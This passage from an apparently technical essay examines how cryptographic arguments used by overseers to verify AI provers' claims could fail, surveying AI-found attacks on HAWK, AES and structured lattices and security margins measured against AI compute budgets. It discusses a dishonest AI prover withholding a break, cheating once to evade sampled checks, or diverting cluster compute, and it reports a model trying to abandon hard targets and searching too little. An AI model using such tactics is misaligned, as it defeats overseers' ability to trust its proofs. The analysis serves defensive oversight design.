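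A less practical proof might change very little. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently the algorithm solved the problems. An algorithm with a running time of n^100 would be polynomial but too slow to use. The 3-SAT claims illustrate the gap between a theoretical result and a practical attack. An attacker can write the search for a SHA-256 collision as a 3-SAT problem, but it takes tens of thousands of variables. An algorithm that ran in 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but with 50,000 variables it would still need about 2^3,200 steps to find the collision.

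A proof that P ≠ NP would be of limited use to overseers, because it would show only that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of some NP problem. Random instances could still be easy, and SHA-256 could still be insecure. The proof would rule out Algorithmica but leave us unsure which of the other four worlds we live in.

Whether P = NP remained an open question in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that this doesn't imply P ≠ NP, but reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Even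 with such a proof, we would still need the same unproven assumptions about hash functions.

### A break that nobody announces

So far we have mostly supposed that everyone learns of a break at the same time. A dishonest prover might know of a break that the verifier's designers don't know about.

People already delay publishing cryptanalytic results, often for good reasons. Anthropic gave its attack on the signature scheme HAWK to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it in July. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic shared its lattice findings with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Google withheld the details of an improved quantum attack on elliptic curves but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden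 Shor Optimization* reports that a French researcher rediscovered the main idea two months later.

Outsiders find it hard to tell what results others are withholding. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter offered two explanations for why the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography in December. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the agency was worried about the lattice results. Cook thought it suspicious that cryptography was missing from recently published AI proofs, but he also saw a reason for doubt, since an attack needs a new idea, whereas proving what most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks nothing.

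Human researchers usually gain by publishing a break of a hardness assumption, so silence is some evidence that nobody has one. Suppose that, before accounting for the silence, there is a 5% chance that somebody has a break. If whoever finds one would publish it nine times in ten, silence lowers this chance to about 0.5%. If they would publish it one time in ten, silence lowers it only to about 4.5%. A dishonest prover's chance of publishing is closer to one in ten than to nine in ten, and may be lower still.

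A forged proof wouldn't reveal the secret either. In the hash-tree argument, the prover shows one value for each leaf the verifier requests, and never the conflicting value. The overseers could rerun a random sample of the computations, which would expose a prover that cheats often. But if they rerun one in a hundred, a prover that cheats only once, on the claim that matters most, has a 99% chance of going undetected.

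A prover in an interactive argument can cheat this way only if it can break a hardness assumption during the session, so a collision method discovered in 2035 gives no reason to doubt a session that ended in 2026. By contrast, an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them after a future break. One-message proofs are also vulnerable to later breaks unless the verifier can establish that the proof existed before the break.

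### Fallbacks and their costs

The most thorough fallback is statistical soundness, which removes the hardness assumption altogether. The protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum works through a computation layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At each step, the prover sends a polynomial of degree 2 and the verifier evaluates it at a random point. Two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most two points, so with 2^128 points to choose from, a false claim passes a step with probability at most 2^−127. A computation a million layers deep and up to 2^40 operations wide takes about 80 million steps, so the total soundness error is still below 2^−100.

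However, the steps have to happen in order. 80 million steps at a millisecond each take about 22 hours, and the verifier has to take part throughout. The Fiat–Shamir transform would remove the interaction, but it would bring back the assumption about a hash function. The computation also needs a regular layout, so that the verifier doesn't have to read a description of every operation. For a general statement in NP, the prover has to send the whole solution first, which may be very long. These requirements seem acceptable for a few critical claims, but not for everything an AI system does.

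Hash-only arguments are a less demanding compromise. They rely on the unstructured scrambling of hash functions instead of on structured mathematical problems. The Block reported that Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, said the lattice results vindicated plans by Bitcoin and Ethereum to rely on hashes alone, though he was discussing signatures. The main drawback is size. A pairing-based proof can fit in a few hundred bytes, while hash-based proofs often take tens or hundreds of kilobytes. The extra size matters little to an overseer who checks a modest number of important claims. Keeping the protocol interactive also removes the need for a random oracle.

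Overseers could also require two arguments for the same statement, based on different assumptions, and accept only if both pass. A cheating prover would then have to break assumptions behind both arguments. Cryptographers already recommend this approach for encryption and signatures. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recommended hybrids, whose security rests on the strongest of several algorithms, after reviewers found a fatal flaw in a claimed attack on lattices. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results gave similar advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. They also recommended systems that can swap algorithms quickly, but this helps only once somebody knows about the break.

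Requiring two proofs that rest on different assumptions means the prover has to produce both and the verifier has to check both. The assumptions may also not fail independently, which makes the benefit smaller. If each had an independent 2% chance of failing, both would fail with probability 0.04%, but if there is a 1% chance that the prover is good enough at mathematics to break both, the combined risk is at least 1%. The two proof systems may also share a weak point, such as the hash function that generates their challenges or the program that translates the claim into a form they can check. A hash-based argument paired with a lattice-based one, with separate code for each, would be better than two variations on the same design.

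### Soundness from unprovable theorems

Hsieh and colleagues propose a new kind of assumption, about which theorems are provable. Their starting point is a one-message argument by Jin, Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan. Its soundness proof covers only those problems in NP for which every false statement has a short refutation in Extended Frege, a standard formal system for proving tautologies (logical formulas that are true in every case). Hsieh and colleagues show that a variant is sound for all of NP if four assumptions hold:

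1. Learning with errors is hard.
2. SXDH, a standard assumption about groups with pairings, holds.
3. Randomness gives efficient algorithms no essential advantage (prBPP = prP).
4. For some constant k, no NP set of formulas both contains infinitely many tautologies and has the following property: the weak mathematical theory APC1 can prove, given the first three assumptions, that every formula of length n in the set needs an Extended Frege proof of size at least n^k.

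Membership in an NP set comes with a short certificate. The last assumption therefore rules out a convenient way to certify that tautologies are hard to prove, if the correctness of the certificates must be provable in APC1. A counterexample to this assumption would answer a challenge that the mathematician Alexander Razborov posed in 2015, using surprisingly simple reasoning. Hsieh and colleagues therefore present their result as valuable whether or not the assumption holds, though they suspect that no such simple answer exists.

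The proposal avoids random oracles, knowledge assumptions and obfuscation, but its theorem needs both lattice and pairing assumptions, so it isn't a fallback for someone who doubts either. The guarantee is also non-adaptive, so it covers only provers that choose the false statement independently of the public setup string. An overseer would have to fix the statement before generating the string, so that an AI prover couldn't study the string before deciding what to claim.

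## What AI systems have broken so far

Most of the evidence on AI attacks against cryptography dates from the second half of 2026, and most of it comes from one company, Anthropic. In July, Anthropic reported attacks on a signature scheme and on weakened versions of several ciphers. In November, it published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. None of this would let a prover cheat in a standard argument today, but it gives some idea of how quickly an AI system can find what human experts missed, and how long people then take to check it.

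### A symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a third-round candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing at the company's prices.

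HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem. A lattice is the grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of a few basis vectors. The same lattice has many bases. Some are good, with short, perpendicular vectors, and others are bad, with long vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The HAWK public key gives the lengths and angles of a bad basis, and an attacker who can work out a good one can forge signatures.

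A two-dimensional example shows the problem. The vectors b₁ = (5, 3) and b₂ = (3, 2) generate the ordinary square grid. The attacker doesn't see these coordinates, only the products b₁·b₁ = 34, b₁·b₂ = 21 and b₂·b₂ = 13, which fix the lengths and the angle. To find a grid vector of length 1, it needs whole numbers x and y such that

34x² + 42xy + 13y² = 1.

One solution is x = 2 and y = −3, since 2b₁ − 3b₂ = (1, 0). This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK uses hundreds, where the known methods take exponential time.

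A symmetry of the lattice, or automorphism, moves every grid point to a grid point and preserves all distances. Every lattice has a trivial symmetry that sends each point to its opposite, which doesn't help an attacker. The square grid also has a reflection that reverses the first axis and leaves the second unchanged. If the attacker can write this reflection in terms of b₁ and b₂, it can solve for the vectors that the reflection reverses. These are all multiples of 2b₁ − 3b₂, so the attacker finds the first axis without searching.

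Researchers had already proved that an efficient way to find a nontrivial symmetry would lead to an attack on HAWK, but nobody knew whether one could feasibly be found until Mythos found one. The resulting attack still takes exponential time because it has to search, but the search is much shorter. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work to recover the key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes the general effect as halving the effective key size. The designers could restore the old security level by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, no production system uses the scheme, and the attack doesn't work on other lattice-based candidates.

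The person running the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. These details, including the cost and the degree of autonomy, come from Anthropic's own account. The attack can be verified without trusting Anthropic, because the company released code that demonstrates it and it is easy to check whether a recovered key works.

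### Seven rounds of AES

AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step called a round. The version with 128-bit keys has ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has, and they had published attacks on seven rounds well before 2026. Mythos made the best attack of one type 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

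Here the attacker can have any messages of its choice encrypted under an unknown key. It first builds an enormous table of the ways the middle rounds can behave. Then it guesses parts of the key, uses the guess to undo some of the outer rounds, computes a fingerprint of the result and looks it up in the table. A match suggests that the guess was right.

In the earlier attack, the fingerprint also depended on an unknown value with 256 possibilities, and the attacker had to do a lookup for each one. Mythos designed a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. As a simpler example, adding an unknown number to every entry in a list doesn't change the differences between entries, so an attacker who stores the differences never has to guess the number. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, and Mythos needed several other optimisations to keep most of the gain.

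The attack remains far from practical. The work it builds on assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which at 16 bytes each would total about 6 × 10^32 bytes. The attack still covers only seven of the ten rounds.

How Mythos found the attack may be more informative. In its first runs, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence, and kept trying to switch to easier targets. The researcher replied with a few short messages asking for hard results worth publishing. Three days after the last message, the model had the main idea. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed AI attack on AES. Failed attacks are supposed to increase confidence in a hardness assumption, so it matters a great deal whether the system really tried. Anthropic's post also gives no count of the targets on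 which Mythos found nothing.

The idea took about a week to find, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went, so experts might have been faster. But nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 messages, so the only way to check it is to go through the analysis.

### Other ciphers, and a hash function for proof systems

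Anthropic also reported preliminary results, including two working attacks on shortened versions of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, and Serpent, an older block cipher.

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, smallest size | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Infeasible | 200–800 times faster, still infeasible |
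| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 message pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
| Salsa20, SHA-1, Poseidon | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 10 times faster |

The improvement on LEA is the largest in the table, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds than the version attacked. Each extra round typically makes an attack much harder, so a practical attack on about half of a cipher's rounds doesn't mean that one on the full cipher is close.

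Poseidon matters most for arguments, because its designers built it for proof systems. A prover sometimes has to prove a statement that itself involves hashing, such as that it has checked an earlier proof, including the hash tree. To do this, it has to express each hash as equations between large numbers. That takes tens of thousands of equations for SHA-256, which shuffles individual bits, but only a few hundred for Poseidon, which adds and multiplies large numbers and raises them to powers. However, Poseidon has less muddle and more mathematics than SHA-256, in the terms that Cook borrowed from Cassels, meaning that it has more of the regular structure that an attacker might exploit.

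So far, the structure hasn't helped much. A tenfold speed-up removes about 3.3 bits of security, which would reduce 128 bits to a little under 125. But this is a first attempt, and the company reports only an upper limit for the gain. An overseer who can handle the larger proofs would do better to use SHA-256.

### How often the attacks work

The HAWK and AES results show what a model can achieve with a large budget and a persistent researcher. To measure performance over many designs, Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built a benchmark called CryptanalysisBench. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the paper. The benchmark has 191 tasks, drawn mainly from designs submitted to four NIST competitions, and divides them into three tiers:

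1. Designs that people have already broken in practice.
2. Designs with no known practical break, both at full strength and in scaled-down versions.
3. Designs in production use, at the limit of what cryptanalysts can attack.

The models tested on the benchmark were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2. They broke 65% to 86% of the first tier. In the second tier, they broke 6 to 12 designs at full strength and 24 to 61 of the scaled-down versions. The abstract reports no break in the third tier.

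A high score in the first tier is hard to interpret because the model's training data may have included the published attack. The full-strength breaks in the second tier are more impressive because no practical attack was known. However, competitions attract many entries, and cryptanalysts give little attention to the ones that don't get far. The results suggest that AI systems can already break many designs that few people have examined, but they provide little evidence about SHA-256, which people have examined for over twenty years.

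This should worry anyone who plans to use a new hash function or an unusual assumption to make proofs shorter. People have done little cryptanalysis of such designs, and an AI prover could do its own.

The models also found two flaws that the benchmark's creators believe were unknown. One lets an attacker recover the key of an encryption scheme called SpoC. The other is an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme. KINDI may still be secure, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The proof of a soundness theorem can contain the same kind of error, and a prover might then be able to cheat even if every hardness assumption is true.

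### The lattice papers of November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an unreleased research version of Claude found. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for problems related to the encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA.

The algorithm attacks structured lattices. In the unstructured form of learning with errors, the designer picks every coefficient independently, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns have 65,536 random coefficients. In a structured form, the designer picks only the first row of 256. Each later row is the row above shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around. This makes keys much smaller and computation faster. The standards use several such blocks. The size of each block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side is roughly the rank, k.

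Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks on structured lattices essentially ignore the structure. The new algorithm exploits that structure. Its running time for a fixed rank is n^O(log n), according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers.

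A running time of this form is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. To see why such an algorithm can be important in theory and useless in practice, suppose that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²). These formulas are made up for illustration:

| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
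| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 | 2^8,000 |

The new attack easily outperforms the old one for very large n, but only at sizes where neither attack is remotely feasible. At the sizes people use, the old attack is far better.

The real standards are in much the same position as the top of the table. Their degree is 256, and the Review Group says the new attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations on their smallest versions, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and make this estimate. The attack doesn't become competitive at higher security levels either, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach those levels by increasing the rank while keeping the degree at 256, and the number of operations needed rises steeply with the rank.

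The result still weakens part of the case for structured lattices. Defenders of ML-KEM used to argue that no known attack exploited the extra structure, but if the new paper is right, one now does. The Review Group expects improvements soon, though it leaves open whether they will make any practical system easier to break. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the group, also expected progress but thought the gap to a practical attack was still very large.

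How much this matters to an argument depends on how its designers stated the assumption. A common version is that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem, which a quasi-polynomial algorithm doesn't contradict. Some soundness proofs need the stronger assumption that even an attacker running for 2^(n^c) steps, for some small constant c, would fail. If such a proof relied on these structured lattices and covered quantum provers, the new algorithm would refute its assumption. The theorem would then no longer apply, even though the known attacks at practical sizes would be no faster than before.

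Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers are favourable to lattice cryptography. The Review Group says they strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattice cryptography. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on unstructured systems, even for quantum computers, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The group regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. The evidence comes from one company's search, and the AES experiment showed that a model can stop searching too early. But the same research model found an attack on structured lattices, so it was evidently capable of serious work in this area.

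Lattice-based arguments can use structured or unstructured lattices. An overseer worried about these results could choose unstructured lattices, but messages would be larger and provers slower. An AI prover can't use the new algorithm without a large quantum computer.

The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It describes their running time as only slightly subexponential and doesn't estimate how much computation they would need at real key sizes. These attacks deserve more attention from overseers than the quantum algorithm, which received most of the publicity, because an AI prover on ordinary chips could in principle use an attack of this type.

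Martin reports that, as of 1 December, no independent mathematician had checked Anthropic's proofs. A computer had checked formal versions of them, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The Review Group called its statement an initial assessment. Caution is warranted because the lattice attack claimed in 2024 turned out to have a fatal flaw.

### Rumours, critics and the government's warning

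The papers appeared after two weeks of rumours that an AI company had learned to factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. Scott Aaronson had written in a blog comment that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies had at least one major cryptographic result. He had also heard rumours about factoring but didn't know how much to believe them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Elon Musk and others then spread the rumour.

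The results behind the rumour that AI had cracked RSA were much weaker than that. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces part of the rumour to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, said the papers only proved, without unproven assumptions, the running time of the number field sieve, a known factoring method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer also used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, which took computing capacity but no new algorithm.

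An advance in factoring might also weaken pairing-based arguments, even though they don't use RSA, if it came from a better number field sieve. A pairing translates the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve into one in a finite field, where the best attacks are relatives of that sieve.

Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the way Anthropic and its rivals handled the affair "a clown show" because they had stayed silent while the rumours grew. Others complained that the announcement caused alarm about a computer nobody has built. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems and only lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The company also said that ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain among the strongest public-key algorithms available, according to Asianet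 Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. Given those statements, the complaint about alarm seems unfair, but the complaint about silence is stronger.

In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies in the US have reported findings that affect "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They added that recent advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They did not name any algorithm or company.

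The agencies can't have meant HAWK, which nobody uses, or a weakened cipher. They could have meant the lattice result, since web browsers already use ML-KEM, but Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research. The NSA spoke of several companies, and the guidance it published the same day left the lattice standards unchanged. In that guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several older methods but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them.

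The wording is also less specific than the headlines suggested, since it could describe an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread threat that is some years away. In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Independent experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). They are right about the public evidence, but the agencies say they have consulted the companies, so they may have seen results that the experts haven't.

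### What follows for soundness

No published result breaks an assumption behind a standard argument. Nobody has reported a faster way to find collisions in SHA-256 or to compute discrete logarithms in the groups that pairing-based arguments use. Unstructured learning with errors looks slightly safer than it did before November. The NSA's statement is why the first sentence says "published", but it gives no reason to suspect any of these assumptions in particular.

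HAWK is the best example of what a break might look like. Its designers and reviewers had good reason to look for the symmetry, and the theory connecting symmetries to attacks was already public, but an AI system supervised by someone outside the field found it for about $100,000. A dishonest prover with a similar budget could break an argument that relied on an equally new assumption.

The attack on HAWK roughly halved the exponent, which is disastrous for a scheme with 64 bits of security but tolerable for one with 256. An overseer could allow for this by choosing parameters that would still be adequate with half as many bits of security. That margin would have been enough to withstand every published AI result on the full-strength schemes discussed here, apart from the weaker designs in CryptanalysisBench. It would not protect against a polynomial-time attack.

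Overseers may also have to act before they know whether a reported attack is real. Demonstrations such as the one on HAWK are quick to check, and a hash collision would be even quicker, since checking it takes only two hash computations. Early warnings are harder to check because they tend to be improved attacks that nobody can run, like the one on AES, or theorems about enormous lattices. An expert may need weeks or months to confirm them. In the meantime, the overseer can lengthen the hashes or rerun more of the prover's work. This effort is wasted if the report is wrong, but that would probably do much less harm than accepting false proofs for several months if the report is right.

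## Security levels measured against AI computing budgets

To choose a safety margin, an overseer needs to know how large an attack is feasible. The definition of soundness refers to "efficient" attacks, but an efficient attack can still be infeasible. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) describes an imaginary algorithm that factors an n-bit number in n^10 steps. The algorithm counts as efficient, but a 2,048-bit number would take it 2^110 steps, or about 41 million years at 10^18 operations a second. A cluster that does 5 × 10^26 operations in three months, roughly what one of the largest AI training runs takes, is about sixty times faster but would still need more than half a million years.

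### Steps, success probabilities and bits

Concrete security replaces "efficient" with two numbers. A protocol is (t, ε)-secure if no prover that takes at most t steps can get a false statement accepted with probability above ε. A prover with a larger computing budget usually has a better chance of success, so a full description would give the smallest possible ε for every t.

Bits of security combine an attack's running time T and success probability ε into one number. *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) gives the standard rule for tasks such as forging a signature, where the attacker can tell whether it has succeeded. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest ratio T/ε over all attacks. Against a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attacker can try every key (T = 2^128, ε = 1) or guess one (T = 1, ε = 2^−128), and the ratio is 2^128 either way. Dividing by ε makes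 sense because an attacker who succeeds one time in a thousand can expect to succeed after about a thousand tries.

Unlike the chance of guessing a key, the chance of finding a collision grows with the square of the number of attempts. N hashes form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair of 256-bit outputs agrees with probability 2^−256, so an attacker can expect a collision after roughly 2^128 hashes. A 256-bit hash therefore gives only 128 bits of security against collisions. However, it is far safer than a 128-bit key against an attacker who can compute only 2^77 hashes. That attacker finds a collision with probability below 2^−102, but would find the key with probability 2^−51.

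The rule also misleads when the attacker's task is to tell two things apart. Arguments that use encryption to hide the verifier's questions depend on a problem of this kind. Random guessing is right half the time, so only the edge over guessing matters. In 2018, Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed letting the attacker answer "don't know", and measuring its advantage as

(β − γ)² / (β + γ),

where β is the probability of a right answer and γ that of a wrong one. Suppose an attacker recognises one case in a million (about 2^−20) and otherwise says "don't know". Then β = 2^−20, γ = 0 and the advantage is 2^−20. If it always answers instead, and is right with probability ½ + 2^−21, then β − γ is again 2^−20 but the advantage is only 2^−40. The formula reflects the fact that it takes about 2^40 tosses to notice such a slight bias in a coin.

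Ignoring this difference produces paradoxes. *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (Lee, 2024) describes a quick test that distinguishes the output of any pseudorandom generator from true randomness with a small edge. For a 128-bit seed, the edge is about 2^−64, so even an ideal generator has little more than 64 bits of security under the simple ratio. Squaring the edge in the ratio raises the figure to about 128 bits.

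Lee objects that Micciancio and Walter's definition still gives a finite number of bits to some schemes that no amount of computing can break. Soundness has the same problem. If the verifier's random checks miss a false statement with probability 2^−80, the ratio gives 80 bits, even though more computing power wouldn't improve the prover's odds. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu say that designers usually accept 80 bits for statistical errors like this one, but want at least 128 bits wherever security depends on limited computing power. An overseer should therefore track the chance that the checks miss a false statement separately from the amount of computation needed to break the scheme. The rest of this section covers the amount of computation.

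### Bits that a reduction loses

Suppose a reduction turns a cheating prover into a collision finder that is 2^30 times slower. A hash function with 128 bits of security then guarantees only about 98 bits for the argument. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) found that designers who chose parameters without accounting for this loss got less security than they wanted, for example in a scheme for authenticating messages among many users.

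The loss can be large even for the hash-tree argument, which is about as simple as arguments get. Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol*, give the best bounds so far. They note that Kilian's own analysis was informal and that Barak and Goldreich's applies only to PCPs with special properties. Let λ be the length of the hash in bits, ℓ the number of leaves in the tree and t the prover's running time. If we treat the hash function as a random oracle, the soundness error is at most the PCP's own error plus about

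t² / 2^λ.

If we assume only that collisions are as hard to find as in an ideal hash function, the added term becomes about

ℓ^(2/3) × (t² / 2^λ)^(1/3).

The difference comes from rewinding. With a random oracle, the committed string can be read directly from the prover's queries. Without one, the collision finder must rerun the prover about ℓ/ε times to reconstruct the string, because each run reveals only a few leaves.

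Chiesa and colleagues also give an analysis that uses the collision finder's average running time instead of its maximum. It assumes that attackers with a limited average running time can't find hash collisions either. The table compares the added terms for a 256-bit hash and a tree with 2^40 (about a trillion) leaves, where the verifier reads 256 leaves. The figures are approximate and leave out constant factors.

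| Prover's budget | Random oracle | Rewinding, maximum time | Rewinding, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^60 hashes | 2^−136 | 2^−19 | 2^−54 |
| 2^77 hashes | 2^−102 | 2^−7 | 2^−37 |
| 2^88 hashes | 2^−80 | No guarantee | 2^−27 |

In the middle row, the maximum-time analysis reruns the prover about 2^47 times, so a prover that takes 2^77 steps becomes a collision finder that takes about 2^124. A brute-force search takes 2^128 steps, only about 16 times as many, so the collision finder's success would hardly contradict the assumption.

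A prover with 2^88 steps may still be unable to cheat. No known attack exploits the gap, which may exist only because the proof is loose. But a tighter proof looks hard to find. Chiesa and colleagues show that significantly improving their bounds would also improve the analysis of Schnorr's protocol, a much simpler scheme that cryptographers have studied since 1989.

In practice, engineers choose parameters from the random-oracle column. This seems reasonable for SHA-256, but not for hash functions with algebraic structure, which don't behave like random oracles even if collisions are hard to find. An overseer who prefers not to rely on the random oracle can make up for the loss with longer hashes. Using 384 bits instead of 256 improves the maximum-time figure in the middle row from 2^−7 to 2^−50.

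### A training run in hashes

The budget of 2^77 hashes is based on a large training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 2^89. One call to SHA-256 on a short input takes a few thousand simple operations, or about 2^12, so the same amount of computing would be enough for about 2^77 calls.

This conversion probably overstates the number of hashes by a factor of ten or so, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, while SHA-256 shifts and combines bits. The budget also assumes that the prover gets the whole cluster for months, which the cluster's operators would presumably notice. A prover that diverted 1% of the cluster could compute about 2^70 hashes.

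The Bitcoin network was computing about 10^21 hashes a second in late 2025, or about 2^95 a year, which is some 260,000 times the training run's equivalent. Mining chips can only mine, so nobody could simply redirect them to search for collisions. But they show how much hashing an attacker could do with purpose-built chips and a very large electricity bill.

| Security level | Training runs needed, at 2^77 hashes each | Time at the Bitcoin network's speed |
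|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 8 | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 8 million | 40 years |
| 128 bits | 2 quadrillion | 11 billion years |

80 bits of security is too little for any important claim. 100 bits is out of reach of a single AI developer today but leaves little margin if attacks improve. 128 bits is safe from brute force, because even with the efficiency of modern mining chips, 2^128 hashes would use as much energy as the world now consumes in several million years.

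### Growth without a new algorithm

The largest training runs have grown by a factor of four or five a year. At a factor of five, an attacker gains about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) a year. One who can compute 2^77 hashes today would reach 80 bits in little more than a year, 100 bits in ten years and 128 bits in 22. The trend can't continue that long, because the largest training run would then be two quadrillion times as large as today's.

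Two factoring records from September 2026 show what more computing power can do with a known algorithm. One was the factoring of RSA-896, the 270-digit number behind some of the RSA rumours. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored it using up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips.

The other record is better documented. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which is slightly smaller at 862 bits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, over two weeks. Lu used the number field sieve and open-source software. AI coding agents helped him move the heaviest parts to graphics chips and tune the parameters. He estimated that this made the main stage, which collects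 useful relations between numbers, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. By that estimate, better engineering contributed about 3.3 bits, as much as seventeen months of growth in computing power.

If each of Lu's chips did 10^15 operations a second, the world record took about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of a large training run. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, a 2,048-bit number is roughly 2^36 times harder to factor than an 862-bit one, so factoring RSA-2048 the same way would take about 2^115 operations, or tens of millions of large training runs. The formula is only approximate, and Root.cz warns against simple extrapolation from the number of bits.

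### Growth against better algorithms

A better algorithm can remove many years' worth of security at once. Mythos's attack on HAWK-256 removed 26 bits of security, about as much as eleven years of fivefold annual growth in computing budgets would.

People can also make such discoveries without AI. In a paper reported in October 2026, researchers from UC San Diego and Inria described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attacker needs temporary access to a device that applies the private key to any number it receives, without the usual padding. After enough queries and a long calculation, the attacker can sign anything without the device. Common RSA signature schemes don't give attackers this kind of access. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the method builds on a 2007 variant of the number field sieve and that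 the team wrote all the code by hand.

The table converts these and other improvements into years of fivefold growth. The RSA step counts come from Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, which noted that the paper still had to pass peer review.

| Improvement | Change in work | Bits lost | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, key recovery | 2^64 to 2^38 | 26 | 11 |
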